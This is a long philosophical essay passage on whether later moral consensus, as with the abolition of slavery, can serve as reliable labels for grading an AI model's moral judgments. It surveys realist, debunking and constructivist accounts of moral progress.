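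He could answer that this happens whenever a new theory spreads, since everyone rejects it at first and then opinion divides. He could add that early societies agreed about slavery because they shared the same biases. Both answers are reasonable, but the second gives up the claim that societies started from different views, which made ethics look like science, and leaves only a change in one direction. If democracy stops spreading at half the world's countries, there will have been no convergence on that issue.

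Much of his evidence also consists of the dates of legal changes. He dates women's suffrage in each country to the first year women could vote in any election. Such dates record what governments did, which may differ from what people believed.

### Who chose the issues?

Huemer writes that it is "difficult to think of any issue" on which attitudes have become less liberal. But he doesn't give a rule for deciding which issues belong on the list, and the strength of his evidence depends on how they were chosen. If nine issues were each as likely to move in an illiberal direction as a liberal one, and moved independently, the chance of all nine moving in a liberal direction would be 1 in 512. But if someone first looked through 40 such issues, the chance of finding at least nine that had moved in a liberal direction would be above 99.9%.

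Some issues don't fit the liberal trend. Huemer himself mentions that a person born in ancient Greece would more likely have accepted homosexuality than someone raised in a strongly Christian or Islamic community today. If so, opinion in parts of the Mediterranean became less liberal on that question and stayed that way for well over a thousand years. Drug law in Britain has also become less liberal. A grocer there could legally sell opium in 1850, but possessing it without authority is now a crime.

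On other issues it is hard to say which direction is liberal. Wider access to abortion frees women from coercion, but anyone who counts the fetus as a person will see it as permitting violence. A defender of the argument could describe a shift in either direction as liberal, so such issues can't test the claim.

A fairer test would choose the issues without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could take every practice that a law code from 1700 required, allowed or punished, decide in advance what would count as a liberal change, and record what happened. I would be surprised if slavery and judicial torture were the only successes on such a list, but the success rate would probably be well below nine out of nine.

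### Regulation and redistribution

Liberal democracies have moved strongly towards regulation and redistribution of wealth in recent decades. In *Debunking leftward progress* (2018), Huemer, a libertarian, denies that his earlier argument implies that this trend is also moral progress. His criterion is whether we can explain a trend satisfactorily without supposing that it leads towards the moral truth. He thinks we can for regulation and redistribution, because they differ in important ways from the earlier examples.

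The 2016 argument relies on four features that make a trend hard to explain away. The trend has lasted for centuries, it has reached nearly every country, it fits with changes on other issues, and it runs against biases that genes or culture tend to produce. Women's suffrage, which Huemer accepts as progress, is a useful test case.

Women's suffrage and redistribution have lasted for nearly the same length of time. New Zealand gave women the vote in national elections in 1893, ten years after Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers. The two differ somewhat more in geographical spread, since nearly every country that holds elections now lets women vote, while the extent of redistribution varies widely. Developers could check how long each change has lasted and how widely it has spread without taking a view on whether it was right.

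Coherence is different. Suffrage plainly fits the moral equality of persons. Redistribution arguably fits it too, but a libertarian will call the taxation that pays for it gratuitous coercion, and a social democrat will dispute that it is gratuitous. We would have to settle that moral question before deciding whether redistribution belongs to the liberal trend, yet we were supposed to use the label to answer it.

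The clearest difference concerns bias. The men who voted for women's suffrage reduced their own share of political power, whereas many voters who support redistribution expect to gain from it. So self-interest explains support for redistribution more easily than it explains men's support for suffrage. We can see this without knowing whether either policy is just, if we know who expected to gain.

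Even so, the bias criterion can mislead in both directions. Enslaved people had an obvious interest in abolition and were right about slavery, so a self-interested belief can be true. A change can also overcome a bias without being an improvement. Huemer lists the belief that one's own children matter more than other people among those that look like products of evolution. If a society persuaded parents to stop favouring their children, the change would meet the criterion, but most people would still think it a mistake.

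The remaining requirement is that the alternative explanation be satisfying. Someone who already opposes redistribution may accept the first plausible account of why voters like it, but demand much more from an account of why voters came to oppose slavery. Michael Fuerstein finds a related problem in the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's theory, which judges progress by the process of change. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* (2025), he argues that the theory cannot support substantive judgments of progress without privileging liberal values and outcomes.

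Developers could reduce this problem by settling on their criteria before they look at particular trends. They could then ask people with opposing politics to rate each trend on its duration, its spread and who stood to gain, using descriptions that conceal the issue. For example, the raters might read only that a group with exclusive power had voted to share it. This would stop the developers from adjusting the criteria to protect conclusions they already held, but it would not show that the criteria pick out moral truth.

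### What realism would justify

If Huemer is right, developers could treat later consensus as fallible evidence of moral truth. He compares our belief that slavery is wrong with a layperson's belief that the earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Most of us have never examined the evidence for that figure, but he argues that we can still know it because our society reached it by a reliable process. He thinks the same holds for our belief about slavery.

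Later moral consensus should be a more reliable signal on some questions than on others. Huemer is more confident about what we should not do, such as hold slaves or torture suspects, than about how we ought to live. He also thinks that some biases, including the preference for compatriots over foreigners, have weakened but not disappeared. On his account, present-day labels could systematically understate our duties to the foreign poor, and a model trained on them would copy that error.

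Developers could more safely train a model on comparisons between an old norm and its replacement than on verdicts about individual policies. Suppose Locke's position had become the consensus and developers used it to grade three policies: persecuting religious minorities, tolerating believers only, and tolerating everyone. They would judge the third policy wrong. But they would correctly rank the second above the first, and that ranking would remain correct after society had accepted atheists.

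Even so, a model trained on these comparisons could learn only to favour the direction of past change. Huemer notes that adultery was once grounds for execution and is now grounds for divorce. A realist expects the trend towards milder treatment to stop at the correct view, but the comparisons don't show what that view is.

### Does progress require moral facts?

Huemer's explanation would be less attractive if we could make sense of moral progress without moral facts. Sauer, who believes in progress but rejects realism, distinguishes two reasons for thinking we can't. One is that moral facts helped bring the progress about. The other, which Sauer attacks, is the weaker claim that without moral facts we couldn't call any change an improvement.

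Things can improve without coming closer to a truth, as wheels have since prehistory. Morality, like a wheel, may have a function. The philosopher Philip Kitcher says that it remedies failures of altruism, which would otherwise lead to conflict, and on this view a norm improves when it does this better. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that this account leaves out much of what we value, such as better treatment of severely disabled people who can neither offer much in return nor organise to demand it. Sauer replies that their families can organise for them.

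Amanda Roth offers another standard, that moral progress consists in solving problems. Sauer tests it with the case of a government that eliminates teenage pregnancy by sterilising all minors. Roth answers that a real solution must not create worse problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. But someone has to supply those values, and people in 1800 might supply different ones from people in 2000. The functional standard faces a similar difficulty, since a society can cooperate smoothly while exploiting a minority.

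Sauer's main objection is that there was never much moral disagreement for realism to explain. He cites a study by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who examined ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperation, including helping kin, returning favours and respecting property. In 99.9% of cases the records described the behaviour as morally good. Sauer adds that realism should lead us to expect disagreement, because difficult truths, such as the basic laws of physics, take experts to discover and few people understand them. He contrasts these with the fact that pain is bad, which nearly everyone knows.

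David Enoch, whom Sauer is answering, reconstructs a realist argument that treats wide agreement as a sign of objective truth. If realists can expect both agreement and disagreement, then neither is much evidence for or against realism. Realists would need to say in advance which questions are easy and which are hard.

The agreement that Curry found is also very general. A society can praise people who help their own group and still raid its neighbours for slaves. Sauer accepts that people disagree about who deserves full moral consideration and calls this one of the most urgent moral disagreements, but he doesn't regard it as a disagreement about basic values. This disagreement is often the one that matters most for grading moral judgments.

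Sauer's view suggests a different account of what a label on slavery would measure. He points out that the features that supposedly give members of one's own group their moral status, such as reason or the capacity to suffer, are just as common outside it. A slaveholder who valued those features in his neighbours was therefore inconsistent when he ignored them in the people he owned. A model trained on texts from before 1800 could notice this inconsistency and reach the later verdict without discovering any new moral fact. The label would then test whether the model extended values already in its sources to people whom many of those sources had left out.

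## Debunking accounts: convergence without moral truth

A slaveholder who noticed his own inconsistency could have resolved it by freeing the people he owned, or by giving up the belief that reason and the capacity to suffer give anyone moral status. Most people today are sure he should have freed them. Debunkers ask where that confidence comes from, and whether we would have it even if it were misplaced.

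### Street's dilemma

The best-known debunking argument, from the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), starts from the claim that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. People nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and have reason to return favours. Hardly anyone believes the reverse, which would have made our ancestors less likely to survive and reproduce.

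The evolutionary influence is indirect. People may inherit an inclination to feel that help calls for help in return, and chimpanzees seem to have something similar, but people don't inherit the belief that one ought to return help. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would presumably be different. Street admits that this evolutionary picture is partly speculative, and her argument depends on it being roughly right.

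A moral realist must then explain how natural selection is related to moral truth, and has two options:

- **There is no relation.** Selection then pushed our beliefs in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our moral beliefs are probably false.
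- **Selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths.** This is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a simpler rival. Judging that a favour calls for a favour was useful because it made people return favours, whether or not the judgment was true. In the same way, a reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface is useful without telling you anything about what you ought to do.

A realist could object that we have had thousands of years to correct our evolved moral beliefs by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed these beliefs a great deal. But when we reflect on a moral judgment, we test it against our other moral judgments, and if most of those are wrong, the test won't help.

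Making beliefs consistent improves them only if they were mostly right to begin with. Suppose someone judges three cases so alike that the same verdict must be right for all of them, then changes any odd one out to match the other two. If she was initially right 70% of the time, independently in each case, this raises her accuracy to 78%, but if she was initially right 30% of the time, it lowers her accuracy to 22%.

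Debunking arguments threaten retrospective labels as well as individual intuitions. Even a verdict that several generations have examined could reflect an error they all share, because they all had the same evolved inclinations. Labels also exist only for questions on which opinion has changed. If natural selection has made people in every period overrate their duties to their own children, opinion on that question may never change, and developers will have no label to correct the error.

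Realists have replied that our beliefs can match the truth even if the truth did not cause them. If survival really is good, then selection would have led us to a true belief, because it favours creatures that value survival. However, this reply relies on the belief that survival is good to defend the process that produced that belief. It shows that the match would be no coincidence if the belief were true, but gives no independent reason to think the belief is true.

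Street's argument casts doubt on the beliefs that moral reflection starts from. It does not explain why opinion about slavery changed between 1800 and 2000. As Huemer points out, genes could not have changed that fast. To debunk the liberal trend itself, we need causes that can change within a few generations.

### Contact and pressure

Contact between societies may explain moral convergence without moral truth. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, discusses Jeroen Hopster's suggestion that countries that trade goods and information will come to share a moral outlook through social conformity. Countries also influence each other through example, bargaining and force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance, came out of United Nations negotiations after a war that had affected most of the world. Reform movements also borrowed each other's arguments,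 which would help explain why opinion moved in the same direction on so many issues.

If contact explains the trend, countries in close contact should come to agree sooner than isolated ones, whatever the merits of the view that spreads. But contact does not explain why the view that spread was liberal. European empires in 1900 were in contact with most of the world and used that contact to spread a belief in racial hierarchy.

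Hopster's appeal to the social function of norms partly fills this gap. An industrial economy can run on wages instead of slavery, and people who trade with strangers need rules that strangers will accept. Societies with similar economies should then develop similar norms even if they have little contact. But industry can also use forced labour. Nazi Germany used forced labourers in its arms factories and stopped because it lost the war. A defender of the functional explanation would have to show that such systems fail for internal reasons.

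Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, gives a longer list of causes of convergence that have nothing to do with rational debate. He criticizes Michael Smith's claim that moral argument tends to produce agreement, replying that people can win arguments for bad reasons, such as good looks or a talent for rhetoric. He also cites a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room judged the movement of a spot of light. Their judgments differed widely at first but grew closer once they had to announce them to a group. The light was not moving, so they were converging on a false answer.

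People can also come to agree without arguing. Under Islamic rule from the 7th century onwards, non-Muslims received legal protection if they paid a special tax, so converting saved them money. Danish nobles in the 10th century had reason to adopt Christianity because the Germans threatened them and the Christians they met were rich. Hassan argues that in both cases people had an incentive to accept the new norms whether or not those norms were true.

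Agreement produced by pressure can outlast the pressure, because the children of converts grow up with the new norms and may hold them sincerely. Scandinavia remained Christian long after the military threat had passed. The survival of a moral view for centuries may therefore be evidence only that parents and schools passed it on.

Hassan thinks that the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to defeat Smith's argument. I doubt this, because a possible explanation can still be worse than Smith's. Fear of dissent in one country and a tax in another would not explain why opinion moved the same way across much of the world. Hassan recognises this problem and suggests that a broader history of moral psychology could solve it, such as Nietzsche's view that the weak promoted equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong. He doesn't defend that history, and he limits his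 argument to public opinion, leaving aside agreement among moral philosophers. His stronger point is that anyone who treats convergence as evidence must first show, from the historical record, that good arguments produced it.

### Self-interest, empathy and wealth

Cofnas offers a mechanism that does explain the liberal direction. Most people dislike being bullied or living in fear, so majorities tend to restrain the powerful when they can. He points out that no nomadic hunter-gatherer society that researchers have observed lets one adult man give orders to another. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that early humans established this equality by banding together against dominant males. Farming later supported much larger populations, with rulers and armies, and these hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed the hunter-gatherers. On this account, the liberal trend is partly a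 return to that earlier equality.

That older equality rarely extended to outsiders. In a survey of small-scale societies that Cofnas cites, warfare caused between 8% and 59% of male deaths. He uses empathy to explain why concern has since spread to other groups. People tend to feel for anyone they see suffering unless fear or hatred prevents it. As societies grow richer and policing improves, people have less to fear from each other. They also see less violence, so it shocks them more. Europeans once watched criminals being burned alive, then watched hangings, then moved the hangings behind closed doors, and many countries eventually abolished the death penalty.

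One group's success can also encourage the next. In 1780 Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, heard a public reading of the new state constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.

Cofnas also challenges some of the evidence for the trend. The American murder rate fell by about half between the early 1990s and 2019, but nobody thinks Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly over that period. If a fall that large can happen without a change in values, Huemer's figures for murder in medieval Europe are weak evidence that values changed.

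This explanation predicts that people will extend equality further to fellow citizens, whom they meet and who can organise, than to foreigners. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% said the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% said it spent too little. That fits the prediction, but Huemer also expects people to favour their compatriots, so the poll doesn't support one account over the other.

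A more serious problem is that Cofnas can explain almost any extension of moral concern. He can cite a group's self-interest if it is able to organise, and empathy if it is not, as with animals. To test the account, researchers would need to predict which groups will gain protection, and when, from facts about their power and their contact with everyone else.

Robin Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* offers a simpler explanation, that rising wealth changes a society's values in predictable ways. He argues that this fits the evidence better than the idea that the world is slowly learning moral truths. An obvious objection is that rich people should then hold more liberal values than their poorer neighbours. Hanson replies that wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For example, richer people save more than poorer people in the same society, but richer societies don't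 save more than poorer ones. Richer individuals also spend a smaller share of their income on medicine, while richer societies spend a larger share.

This answer is fair, but it makes the wealth explanation harder to test. Researchers could compare millions of individuals within countries, but only about 200 countries with each other, and those countries copy one another. Hanson also needs to explain why wealth should make people more liberal rather than, say, more protective of what they own. Cofnas's explanation is that people who feel safe are freer to sympathise with others.

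### Does the explanation need moral truth?

Street's argument also has a broader version from 2023, called the contingentist dilemma. It replaces natural selection with any influence on our moral beliefs that is not reliably connected to the truth, such as upbringing, group loyalty or bias. This avoids the problem that evolution is too slow to explain recent changes, and it is compatible with moral progress. The dilemma is an argument against non-naturalism, Huemer's kind of realism, which holds that moral facts cause nothing and that we know them through rational intuition.

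If the contingent influences on our moral beliefs have no relation to moral facts, our beliefs have probably missed those facts. If there is a relation, non-naturalists must use it to explain moral progress, and their explanation compares badly with those of social science. For example, researchers can test the claim that trade makes countries think better of each other, and so makes them more peaceful, by checking whether peace follows trade. The claim that reformers intuited the wrongness of war is much harder to test, because a reformer who grasps a truth may look exactly like one who is confidently mistaken.

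A non-naturalist can object to how the dilemma defines "contingent". An influence counts as contingent only if it is not reliably connected to moral truth. Calling upbringing and public debate contingent therefore assumes that they are unreliable, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Even if the dilemma succeeds, retrospective labels could still be useful. The dilemma is compatible with views on which moral facts are natural facts or depend on our attitudes, and people might learn about such facts in ordinary ways.

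In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) agrees that Cofnas has explained the liberal trend without needing the moral facts that Huemer believes in. But he defends a view he calls Enlightened Self-Interest Realism, which holds that moral truths are truths about what best serves people's own ends. If this is right, pursuing self-interest is a way of finding moral truths. Oppressed people have an interest in equal rights and eventually fight for them, which gives their oppressors an interest in granting those rights.

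Arvan argues that history could help confirm the theory, because each version predicts a different route to liberal values. The philosopher David Gauthier derives fairness from a bargain over harms that markets impose on people, such as pollution. Arvan's own version starts from the fact that nobody knows their future, which makes it prudent to obey rules against things like theft and murder.

Historians could perhaps find out which of these routes people took. Such evidence would support a theory of how self-interest leads to liberal rules, but it would not show that the rules are morally right because they serve our interests. Cofnas predicts the same behaviour without making that claim.

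Arvan also admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression throughout their lives, and he leaves open whether moral rules applied to them. A slaveholder who died rich in 1790 might have made no mistake about his own interests. If so, Arvan's theory would give developers who grade moral judgments little reason to mark the slaveholder's defence of slavery wrong.

### What a debunked label can still tell us

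We can sometimes explain a belief without assuming that it is true and still treat it as evidence. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so the barometer helps predict storms without causing them. Cofnas aims to show only that we don't need moral truth to explain why people became liberal. He avoids asking what people would have believed if liberalism had been false, partly because many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. But developers need to know whether the causes of agreement are more common when the agreed answer is right.

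Self-interest could meet that condition. Suppose groups that gain power abolish any rule that burdens them, and 80% of wrongful rules burden such a group, compared with 40% of justified ones. Abolition is then twice as likely if the rule was wrong, so it should raise our confidence that the rule was wrong from 50% to 67%, even if the group thought only of itself. These figures assume that a burden on people counts against a rule. That is a moral belief, and Street would ask where we got that belief.

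The explanations therefore differ in how much a label would still tell us:

| What produced the agreement | What the label indicates |
|---|---|
| Threats or rewards | What the people in power wanted |
| Copying another country | Whatever that country's own agreement indicated |
| Demands by a newly powerful group | That the old rule burdened the group |
| Consistency reasoning | That the old view conflicted with firmer beliefs |
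| Experience of the results | What the old practice led to |

Hopster includes consistency reasoning and lessons from history among his explanations of convergence because neither requires mind-independent moral facts. But both can improve people's beliefs. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may be unable to find a relevant difference between the two. If she gives up the meat, her view fits better with her other beliefs. She could also become consistent by accepting dog fighting, so the result depends on which belief she held more firmly. Experience can correct factual mistakes more directly. After 1945 people knew far more about where racist government could lead, although they still had to judge that the result was terrible.

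How much these processes help depends on whether people's initial moral beliefs were mostly right. If Street's no-relation option is correct, they probably weren't, and labels based on later consensus would be worthless. But so would the judgments of people alive now, so a debunking argument this general gives developers no reason to prefer today's raters to later consensus. Narrower arguments are more useful for choosing between labels because they cast doubt on only some of them.

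### Could a maladaptive change be progress?

In his later writing on cultural drift, Hanson argues that selection between cultures has become too weak to stop norms from becoming maladaptive, meaning that they make a population less able to sustain itself. The world once had many small cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed some of those whose norms served them badly. Today there are fewer independent cultures, because much of the world shares the norms of a global elite. Peace and wealth also allow a culture to survive harmful norms for longer, while norms change faster than before. Hanson's main example of maladaptive change is falling fertility, and he expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become much more important.

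A weakness of this account is that cultures also grow by persuasion. A culture with few children can last a long time if it keeps attracting children from other cultures. It is also hard to tell which current norms are maladaptive, apart from those that clearly reduce the birth rate.

Hanson judges changes by whether they are adaptive, so a change could fail his standard and still be moral progress. Suppose a society stops pressuring women to have children they don't want, and fertility falls to 1.4 children per woman, when about 2.1 are needed to replace the population. Each generation will be about two-thirds the size of the last, and after three generations the society will have shrunk by 70%. The change is maladaptive, but the women were still entitled to choose. The eventual disappearance of the society might also be a serious loss, and people who agree about the women's freedom may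 disagree about how to weigh it against that loss.

How much a norm's adaptiveness matters depends partly on what morality is. If natural selection has no relation to moral truth, then a norm's success in sustaining a population is no evidence that it is right. Weaker selection might remove a source of error, but it would not push anyone towards the truth. If the function of morality is to help people cooperate, as Philip Kitcher thinks, then adaptiveness matters more, because a society has to survive for its members to cooperate.

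Differences in fertility could also reverse a moral consensus without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 90% of a population accepts the new freedom and has 1.4 children per woman, while the other 10% rejects it and has 3.15. If all children keep their parents' view, only 44% of the population will accept the freedom after three generations. A developer who used the new majority view as a label would mark the earlier one wrong because of birth rates alone. To detect this, the developer would need to know how much of the shift came from people changing their minds and how much came from differences in fertility.

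## Constructivist accounts: correctness as the outcome of the right process

Constructivists think that some ways of reaching agreement help make a moral view correct, though nobody thinks a view is correct because the people who hold it had more children. The history of a consensus therefore matters more on this account than on any other.

John Rawls, whose theory of justice is a model for much constructivist work, distinguished three kinds of procedure, and *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) applies the distinction to moral change. When people divide a cake, they know in advance that equal shares are fair, and they can secure them by having the person who cuts the cake take the last slice. In a criminal trial, we also know in advance that the right result is to convict the guilty and only the guilty, but even a careful jury can get it wrong. In a fair bet, no division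 of the money is right beforehand, and whatever the players end up with is fair because they followed the rules.

For Huemer, moral history is at best like the trial, a fallible way of finding an answer that is correct independently of the process. A pure proceduralist thinks it could be like the bet, where following the right process makes the result correct. But no society has ever followed the ideal rules. The consensus of 2000 came from a process that broke them, so it counts only to the extent that the violations didn't change the outcome.

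### Three gradings of one defence

A planter in 1750 might argue that slavery is permissible because Africans cannot govern themselves and the colony would fail without their labour. Constructivists disagree about how to grade his argument.

Sharon Street, whose dilemma was aimed at realists, is a constructivist. According to Schwartz and Velasco (2019), she thinks a moral claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, the standpoint of someone who already values some things. Walden contrasts her with the Kantian Christine Korsgaard, who thinks practical reasoning commits anyone who engages in it to certain moral duties. Street thinks it commits us to very little, and that the content of a person's reasons comes from their particular values.

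To grade the planter, then, we would need to know what else he values. If he values his neighbours because they can reason and suffer, he is like Sauer's inconsistent slaveholder, and his defence scores 0. But if he cares only about his family and his rank, and would still do so if he knew all the facts, his defence may be correct for him. A woman he has enslaved could be just as correct to judge that she should resist. There would be no single label, and the consensus of 2000 would apply to the planter only if it followed from values he shared. Maclure, who defends a version of Street's view, gives a larger role to the history of people developing morality together. That makes a planter with such isolated values less likely, but it doesn't rule him out.

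Contractualists would give the planter a 0 whatever he values. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. An enslaved person can reasonably reject a principle that lets others own her, because it burdens her far more than its absence would burden the planter. Rawls's test gives a similar result. He asks what terms free and equal citizens would agree to if they did not know who they were (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*). They would hardly agree to slavery, since they might turn out to be slaves.

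Jürgen Habermas puts more weight on discussion. He thinks a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in an argument free of coercion. The planters of 1750 had no such argument with the people they owned, so their agreement with each other did not make slavery legitimate. A single careful person could have applied Scanlon's test in 1750, and the slaveholder's defence would have failed it even if the whole colony had approved. For both philosophers, the later consensus is at most a check on our own judgment of what people could accept.

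Philip Kitcher treats morality as a way of solving problems and does not appeal to a final standard. In his method, "democratic contractualism", everyone whom a matter might affect discusses it with the best available information, treating one another with sympathy and as equals. People raise a situation they want relief from, the others consider whether it is urgent, and the group tries out responses until it finds one that everyone affected would endorse. Kitcher writes that progress "happens when justification sticks", meaning that a change is progress if it would survive an endless series of such discussions.

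Enslaved people had been running away and rebelling long before 1750, so there was a problem to discuss. Kitcher would grade the planter's defence as a failed response to it and abolition as progress. But that label is provisional, because 2000 is only one point in a discussion that has no end. His method is also better suited to grading a change from one practice to another than to grading a single statement.

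Developers could not use the slavery label to confirm that Kitcher's method works, because he identified its rules partly by studying cases he already considered progress. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* lists these cases as the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. Checking the method against them would be like testing a model on its training data. A fair test would need moral changes that Kitcher had not used.

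### Williams's test for coerced agreement

*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) offers a test that requires much less than an ideal conversation. Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

The British philosopher starts from the axiom that might does not make right. Some rulers don't claim to be right. In at least one period, Spartan officials taking office renewed a declaration of war on the Helots, the people Sparta held in bondage, and the Helots fought back when they could. But a master who tells his slaves that it would be wrong to run away is claiming authority over them, so he owes them a reason. If they accept it only because he has beaten and drilled them into doing so, he is still relying on force alone.

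The difficulty, as Williams says, is deciding what counts as "produced by". Governments force children to attend mathematics lessons, and this does not discredit arithmetic. In an earlier version of the test, he asked whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Imagine that enslaved people have learned from their masters' preachers that slavery is just, and begin to reflect:

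1. We believe this only because the preachers taught it to us.
2. The preachers have the authority to teach it only if the system that gave them their position is just.
3. The masters and their preachers had reasons to believe it and teach it whether or not it was true.

After this, they have no reason left to believe what the preachers said. A pupil who reflects on her mathematics lessons is in a better position, because she can check the sums herself and her teachers had no obvious reason to teach false ones.

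Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle detects circular justification, a fault in how people form beliefs, and so catches cases in which nobody dominates the believer. Some people accept a regime because its power over others is part of their identity. A poor white colonist in 1750 might be an example, since slavery did not coerce him but ranked him above the enslaved. Aytac considers catching such cases a problem for Williams's theory of legitimate government, but it is an advantage for grading moral judgments, because the colonist's approval of slavery is suspect even if nobody forced it on him.

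A belief that fails the test may still be right. *Prospects* makes this point about oppressed people who learn that they acquired a belief under coercion but think they would have reached it anyway. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, reads Williams as asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. If they would not, a developer should remove the label, because the test does not justify reversing it.

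Together with the conditions that Habermas and Kitcher set, Williams's test suggests four questions to ask about any later consensus:

- Could people dissent without risking their safety or their living?
- Did the people whom the practice affected take part in the argument?
- Did those who agreed have accurate information about the practice and its victims?
- Would they keep the belief if they knew how they came to hold it?

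The agreement among planters in 1750 that slavery was acceptable fails on at least the second and third questions. The consensus against slavery in 2000 does better, although most people learned it in schools the state made them attend. They could also read what former slaves had written, and few would change their minds if reminded that a teacher had told them slavery was wrong. Historians can investigate the first three questions, but answering the fourth would require telling people where a belief came from and seeing whether they keep it.

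The checklist works badly when nobody complains. Kitcher uses the term "false consciousness" for cases in which a society reserves some ways of life for one group and the excluded group accepts this. In the extreme case everyone accepts it, so nobody brings the problem to the meeting. He proposes that societies review such restrictions periodically even if nobody has challenged them. *Prospects* replies that a pure proceduralist can't explain why they should, because if nothing outside the procedure makes a practice wrong and nobody brings a complaint to it, there is no fault to find. The paper would rather give up the duty to review than bring in an outside standard. Developers who took the same position would have no label for an injustice that its victims had learned to accept.

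### Two orders of argument

People can meet every condition on the checklist and still reach opposite conclusions. For example, a community might have to decide whether a poor man may sell himself into lifelong service to feed his children. Its members believe that free agreements are binding and that nobody may own another person. One speaker points out that they already allow ten-year contracts and asks why a longer one should be different. Another describes a man who regrets the bargain the next morning, tries to leave, and is dragged back by his master's men.

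If the members hear about the ten-year contracts first, they may adopt the principle that a free agreement is binding for its full term. The runaway then looks like someone breaking his word. If they hear about the runaway first, they may decide that no agreement can take away a person's right to leave, and amend the ten-year contracts to match. Either way, their beliefs end up consistent, and nobody has lied to or threatened them.

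A simple model shows when the order matters. Opinion runs from −1 (forbid the sale) to +1 (permit it). An argument moves people by 0.3 if they are undecided or already lean its way, and by 0.1 if they lean the other way.

| Starting opinion | After hearing the case for permitting first | After hearing the case for forbidding first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

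People who start undecided end up on the side they heard first, while people who start with a clear view keep it and hold it more strongly. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and gave each argument a fixed weight would reach the same conclusion whichever side they heard first. Constructivists can't easily call the effect of order a mistake on that basis, because they think that fitting new judgments to old ones is a large part of moral reflection. Carlsmith describes philosophers as seeking a "reflective equilibrium" that best harmonises their intuitions with their principles, and notes that they can differ over which harmony to accept.

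Kitcher thinks separate traditions can make different kinds of progress, and that beyond a core of ethical truth there are questions that may have more than one acceptable answer. Developers who agreed would label only the questions on which people had reached the same answer by different routes, so they would leave lifelong service unlabeled.

Another reply uses the fourth question on the checklist. Members of the community could learn that they would have reached the opposite view if the speakers had gone in the opposite order. Knowing this about where their belief came from would give them a reason to hold it less firmly. Some might become undecided again, which would mean the earlier consensus was never a good label. Others might still find one argument better after hearing both orders, and their agreement would then count for more.

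### Why prefer the later agreement?

If a view were correct simply because a society agreed on it, the planter's defence of slavery would be right in 1750, wrong in 2000, and right again in 2200 if slavery returned by popular agreement. Grading by later consensus would then only replace one period's opinion with another's.

Constructivists usually reply that only later people can consider both the earlier and the later reasons. Williams points out that once people have asked whether a hierarchy is legitimate, they can't justify it by saying that it exists. People in 2000 knew that question and some of the answers that had failed. This gave them an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because most of them had never read a defence of slavery. They had inherited their conclusion from people who argued about it, so the quality of that earlier argument is what matters.

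Williams had little interest in telling past societies where they went wrong, which he compared to imagining oneself as "Kant at the court of King Arthur". He allowed that we may consider some of their beliefs false, but he thought we then owe a theory of error, an account of why they made the mistake. Developers could require such an account before using a label. It is fairly easy to give one for slavery, since planters profited from believing that Africans were unfit for freedom and silenced the people best placed to refute them. Saying only that people then were less enlightened would not meet the requirement.

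### Do the conditions decide the answer?

The conditions for an ideal conversation may already contain the conclusion that participants are supposed to reach through it. Kitcher requires participants to treat one another as equals, and a planter who treats an enslaved woman as an equal has given up most defences of slavery before the discussion starts.

Conditions that assume fewer values are easier to defend but settle fewer questions. If we remove the requirement of equality and sympathy, the planters must still hear the enslaved and get their facts right, but they need not care what happens to the enslaved. Many planters would refuse to give up their property and the enslaved would refuse to remain property, so there would be no agreement to use as a label. Williams's principle rests only on the claim that force can't justify itself, which the planter concedes as soon as he offers an argument.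 However, the principle can only discount the agreement of people whom slavery had trained to accept slavery.

The same problem arises for accounts of the social conditions of progress. Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, argue that people who grow up with signs of threat from outsiders develop "exclusivist" moralities, which limit concern to their own group. Their later book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, calls inclusive morality a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome harsh conditions such as physical insecurity, parasites, severe competition between groups and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation. In their review, *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) stress that a threat need not be real to produce exclusivist moralities.

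A more hostile reviewer, in The New York Review of Books, objects that Buchanan and Powell measure progress by the values of American liberals of their own time. People who have lost their livelihoods may care more about economic security than inclusion, and poor countries may put the relief of poverty first. Buchanan and Powell reply that anyone who endorses unequal basic status must justify it. The reviewer thinks this merely restates the presumption in favour of equality, and points out that earlier theorists of social evolution were just as confident, including Beatrice Webb, who thought social evolution had reached a higher phase in Stalin's Soviet Union.

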